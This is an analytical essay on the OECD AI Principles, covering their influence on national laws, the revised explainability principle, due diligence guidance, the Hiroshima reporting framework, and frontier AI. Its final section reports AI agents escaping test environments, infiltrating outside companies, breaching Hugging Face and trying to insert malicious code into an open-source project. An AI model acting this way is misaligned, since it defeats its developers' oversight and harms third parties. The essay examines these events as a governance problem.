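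Even Adherents define AI differently in their national laws. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines the two OECD versions. It follows the revised definition in describing systems that "infer" outputs and differ in autonomy and adaptability, but it follows the 2019 version in saying that they influence "real" environments. Japan's 2025 law promoting AI uses different terms and covers technologies that artificially replace human abilities such as reasoning and judgement. Japan is an Adherent and led the G7 work behind the Hiroshima reporting framework, so its choice shows that even a close partner of the OECD may see no need for the OECD's definition.

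### The same definition with different duties

Borrowed wording is strong evidence that the OECD influenced the scope of these laws, but it does not show whether the OECD also influenced their obligations. Colorado and Texas, for example, adopted nearly identical definitions but different obligations. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, and to assess the impact of the systems they used. Texas mainly prohibited AI built or used with harmful intent, for instance to encourage self-harm. An employer with the same recruitment software in both states would have had far more to do in Colorado. Colorado's legislature postponed its law before it took effect, so the borrowed definition imposed no duties there for two years.

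The EU AI Act shows the same separation on a larger scale. It sorts AI by risk:

- It prohibits some practices, such as scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases.
- It imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems.
- It requires transparency for a limited set of other systems.
- It has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Under the AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover. The Recommendation contains no risk tiers, prohibitions or fines. The Council of the European Union summarised the final compromise under 14 headings and mentioned the OECD under only one, the definition. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that were more common elsewhere.

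The EU has since revised some of these obligations through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed the high-risk requirements by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, and it added two prohibitions, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out. These changes matter more to most companies than the wording of Article 3(1), and legislators could not have worked out from the Recommendation which delay to choose or which practices to ban.

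The OECD AI Principles may still have shaped the substance of the high-risk requirements, which cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. All of these have counterparts in the principles. But the Commission's own expert group published ethics guidelines on much the same themes in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted the Recommendation, so the overlap cannot show which text the EU's drafters relied on.

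The principles themselves are easier to see in policies without legal force. The OECD names Israel and the United Kingdom as countries whose cross-sectoral AI principles reflect its own. The UK's principles, published in 2023, cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision, all of which are also in the Recommendation. The government asked existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields and chose not to put them into statute at first, partly because it feared new legal duties would hold back innovation.

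## Enforcement and frontier AI

The Recommendation carries no sanctions, and no institution has powers over it comparable to those UK regulators already had when their government asked them to apply its AI principles. If a ministry in an adhering country refused to explain how its software assessed benefit claims, a claimant who lost her benefits could not complain under the Recommendation, because it has no complaints procedure.

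The principles' wording would also make a complaint hard to decide. The phrase "as appropriate" appeared four times in the ten principles of 2019 and appears seven times in the OECD's current text. One addition is in the clause on overriding dangerous systems, and the other two soften the calls for AI actors to cooperate with suppliers and users on risk and for governments to make their rules compatible. The call to protect the integrity of information applies only where "technically feasible".

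These phrases are defensible because the same text has to cover both a spam filter and a system that can write its own software. A fixed duty that suited one would be absurd for the other. EU legislators handled this by sorting systems into categories with different duties, while the Recommendation leaves the sorting to whoever has to comply.

Reviews are unlikely to fix this quickly. Under the Council's timetable, a weakness that became obvious in 2030 might not be reviewed until 2039. Even an early review would examine how the text is working across all Adherents, not settle a dispute about a particular country.

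### Did the 2024 revision weaken the right to challenge a decision?

Principle 1.3 matters most to people on the receiving end of an AI system, and the 2024 revision is open to the charge that it left them worse off. The two versions offer different information to two groups:

| Group | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone whom a system affects | Information to help them understand the outcome | Plain information on data, factors, processes or logic, "where feasible and useful" |
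| People whom it affects adversely | Plain information on the factors and logic, so that they can challenge the outcome | Information that enables them to challenge the output |

Under the 2019 text, a bank whose AI system rejects a loan application should tell the applicant in plain terms which factors counted and what logic led to the refusal. Under the 2024 text, the bank could answer that its model is too complex for such an explanation to be feasible. It should still give the applicant information that enables her to challenge the refusal, because the feasibility condition does not apply to that provision. But the text no longer specifies what this information must include, so the bank could argue that a list of the data it held and an address for appeals would be enough.

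The revision also broadened the principle by extending plain explanations to everyone a system affects. In the 2024 implementation report, the OECD called the changes clarifications and gave no reason for the new condition. It gave reasons two years later in guidance for companies: making a system explainable can reduce its accuracy, compromise privacy or security, and impose costs that small firms struggle to bear. In the same guidance, the OECD (2026) told companies to explain the logic and main parameters of automated decisions, especially those that significantly affect individuals. This restores some of what the revision removed, but in a document with even less standing than the Recommendation.

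The charge is therefore right about explanations but overstated about rights, because neither version entitled anyone to have a decision reviewed. Both asked AI actors, most of which had not committed to the text, to supply information. People need a law to contest a decision, such as the EU's data protection regulation or Norway's Public Administration Act, both of which the OECD lists as examples of the principle in practice.

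### Due diligence and the complaints route

Supporters of soft law reply that governments can agree on it quickly and that legislators can give it legal force later. The Recommendation took only a year to negotiate, and its definition of an AI system ended up in binding law, though it is less clear that the duties it sets out did.

The OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are a better example of duties becoming law. They are voluntary standards on how companies should treat workers, communities and the environment. Under them, companies should carry out due diligence, which means looking for and dealing with harm that they or their business partners might cause. The law firm Freshfields points out that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and national supply chain laws now impose binding due diligence duties, which also apply to certain AI-related risks.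 The OECD notes that such laws increasingly include expectations drawn from its guidelines.

In 2026 the OECD connected the guidelines to its AI work. AIGO and the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct oversaw the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February. It describes six steps for a company:

1. Build responsible conduct into its policies and management.
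2. Identify actual and potential harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track the results.
5. Report publicly on what it has done.
6. Help to put right any harm that it caused or contributed to.

The guidance is for investors, cloud providers and firms that only use AI, as well as developers. It remains voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law.

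Civil society groups and trade unions wanted the guidance to go further. OECD Watch, a network that campaigns for stronger use of the guidelines, spent two years pressing for a tougher text. Its *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* says the network was "disappointed" that the final version does not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. NOVA BHRE's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the committee representing trade unions at the OECD welcomed the guidance but thought it had failed to deliver on its potential. The OECD avoided a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. The guidance does mention some risks, such as harmful working conditions among people who label training data. But each company sets its own priorities, so a company with something to hide could choose priorities that leave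 it out.

Unlike the Recommendation, the guidelines for multinationals have a complaints route. Governments that adhere to them run National Contact Points, offices that promote the guidelines and handle complaints about companies. A trade union or campaign group, for example, can submit a case. The office decides whether the complaint deserves further examination, offers mediation, and publishes a statement on the outcome. It cannot fine a company or force it to take part.

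The OECD expects these offices to use the AI guidance when they consider alleged breaches. Australia's office (AusNCP) already promotes it, and AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes it as the most comprehensive guidance available on managing AI risk. Workers who label violent images for a developer's contractor could, for instance, argue that the developer had failed to check their working conditions. They would have to allege a breach of the guidelines for multinationals, because the Recommendation gives no ground for a complaint.

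A complaint about the safety of frontier AI would be harder to bring. The complainant would need evidence from internal tests, which usually only the developer has, and the office might have to assess a harm that had not yet happened.

### What the principles ask of frontier developers

After discussions about loss of control, the OECD added a clause to principle 1.4 on overriding, repairing or decommissioning misbehaving systems. This clause is the part of the Recommendation most relevant to frontier AI. The principle applies throughout a system's lifecycle, which the OECD defines to include building and testing, so it covers a model that has never been released.

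The text gives developers few instructions, however. It sets no capability threshold, meaning a level of ability (such as being able to help an amateur attack a power grid) at which extra safeguards become necessary. It does not specify which tests to run before release, who should see the results, or when to stop training a model. Developers can decide for themselves what counts as "undue harm" or "undesired behaviour".

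The due diligence guidance is more specific. The OECD suggests that developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and plan who will respond if something goes wrong. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could start with a smaller or weaker one. Under the guidance, a developer should stop development and deployment if significant harm is imminent or severe harm is already occurring, until it can manage the risk.

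The advice comes close to a stopping rule, but it doesn't define when harm is imminent. It also comes late if severe harm is already occurring. The OECD presents its practical examples as possibilities to adapt, not as a checklist, so a developer could omit any of them and still say it was following the guidance.

Some Adherents noticed the gap before the 2024 revision. One told the OECD that the principles helped outline objectives, but that more work might be needed to assess how well they dealt with the risks of frontier AI. It also wanted additional standards and techniques for checking that developers were following the principles. Others recommended examining whether the principles applied to frontier models. Those who doubted that the principles were enough wanted further measures, such as regulation.

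The OECD did not name these governments, and only one of them made the remark about effectiveness. The remark is still notable because the report was otherwise favourable to the principles. The OECD concluded that the principles "remain fully relevant", including for analysing generative AI, and ministers approved a revision that contained no thresholds or required tests. The principles may well be a useful list of topics for officials studying a new technology, but they are not a safety standard for the companies building it.

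### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD's most direct evidence about companies' conduct comes from the Hiroshima reporting framework. In 2023 the G7 countries published a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, with 11 actions on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident reporting. The following year they asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether organisations that chose to follow the code were applying it. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took part, including developers of advanced AI and auditing firms.

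*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, dates the framework's launch to 7 February 2025. Twenty-five organisations reported that year. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with different questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September, and four more had appeared by 19 November.

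The participation of the main model developers is uneven:

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, as of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Promised, but not listed |
| Mistral AI | No | Promised, but not listed |
| Meta, xAI | No | No |
| Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek | No | No |

Amazon and Mistral AI still had time to report, because the OECD accepts reports throughout the year and will use those submitted by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis. The absence of Chinese companies is unsurprising in a scheme that the G7 created, but it means the scheme lacks reports from the developers of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The total number of reports is a poor guide to coverage of frontier AI, because the OECD's list includes organisations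 such as the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in Korea.

In the first round of reports, developers of highly capable models described thresholds that trigger additional safeguards, so some companies had adopted a tool missing from the Recommendation. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger firms were testing watermarks and other ways to mark AI-generated content, but that few organisations had adopted them. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts.

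It is harder to tell whether the framework changed any of this. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) noted that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on their approach. Hersey also reported that responses varied widely, partly because the form was so unstructured. Version 2.0 should make comparison easier because it combines tick-box answers with written descriptions.

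Several participants credited the exercise with improving communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is evidence of changed conduct, but it comes from the companies themselves and concerns internal coordination. The benefits the OECD lists do not include any decision to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. This is a reasonable concern, because a company that admitted a failure could rank below one that concealed it. Checking the reports would reduce this risk, but the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. Taking part also does not certify that an organisation follows the code. The G7 governments had asked for a way to monitor the code, but the framework only gives organisations a place to publish statements about it. G7 ministers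 still commended the revised framework in May 2026, in a statement reproduced by the G7 Research Group.

Publication has some value even without verification, because journalists, customers and courts can compare a company's description of its safeguards with what the company does.

### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from their developers' test environments. An OECD blog post of 4 December mentions incidents involving agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes agents that infiltrated outside companies and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

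Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all submitted Hiroshima reports in 2025. Reporting did not prevent the escapes, but no disclosure scheme could fairly be expected to do that. It is fairer to ask whether readers could have learned from the reports that safeguards were weak.

The second round of reports helps somewhat. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 had specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach as well as the model. This gap is significant because an agent needs such connections to get out of a test environment. But the OECD published the finding on 1 December, after the incidents, and an annual report would be a slow way to learn of a breach anyway.

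Principle 1.4 applies to these events, since the agents were AI systems under test and their behaviour was clearly undesired. The principle does not require a developer to report an escape or let outsiders investigate, so governments had to rely on other instruments. California has a mandatory reporting law, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet its threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. According to GovAI, the investigations that did take place were voluntary and too limited to answer some important questions. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

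Binding rules also had serious gaps, but they gave officials a threshold to apply and an authority to receive the notification, and California could ask a court to hold the company responsible. The Recommendation provides none of these. It also does not address the details that GovAI criticizes, such as which incidents count and who investigates them, though a future OECD standard could.

The OECD mainly contributed information. Its AI incident monitor has an entry on the escapes, and its staff analysed what companies had reported about agents. Three outside researchers, writing in their own names in the 4 December post, discussed what governments should do when they cannot estimate how likely a harm is. They recommended reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far damage can spread and staying able to adapt. This advice is sensible for a government preparing for the next escape,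 but it would not help a developer decide when to halt a test.
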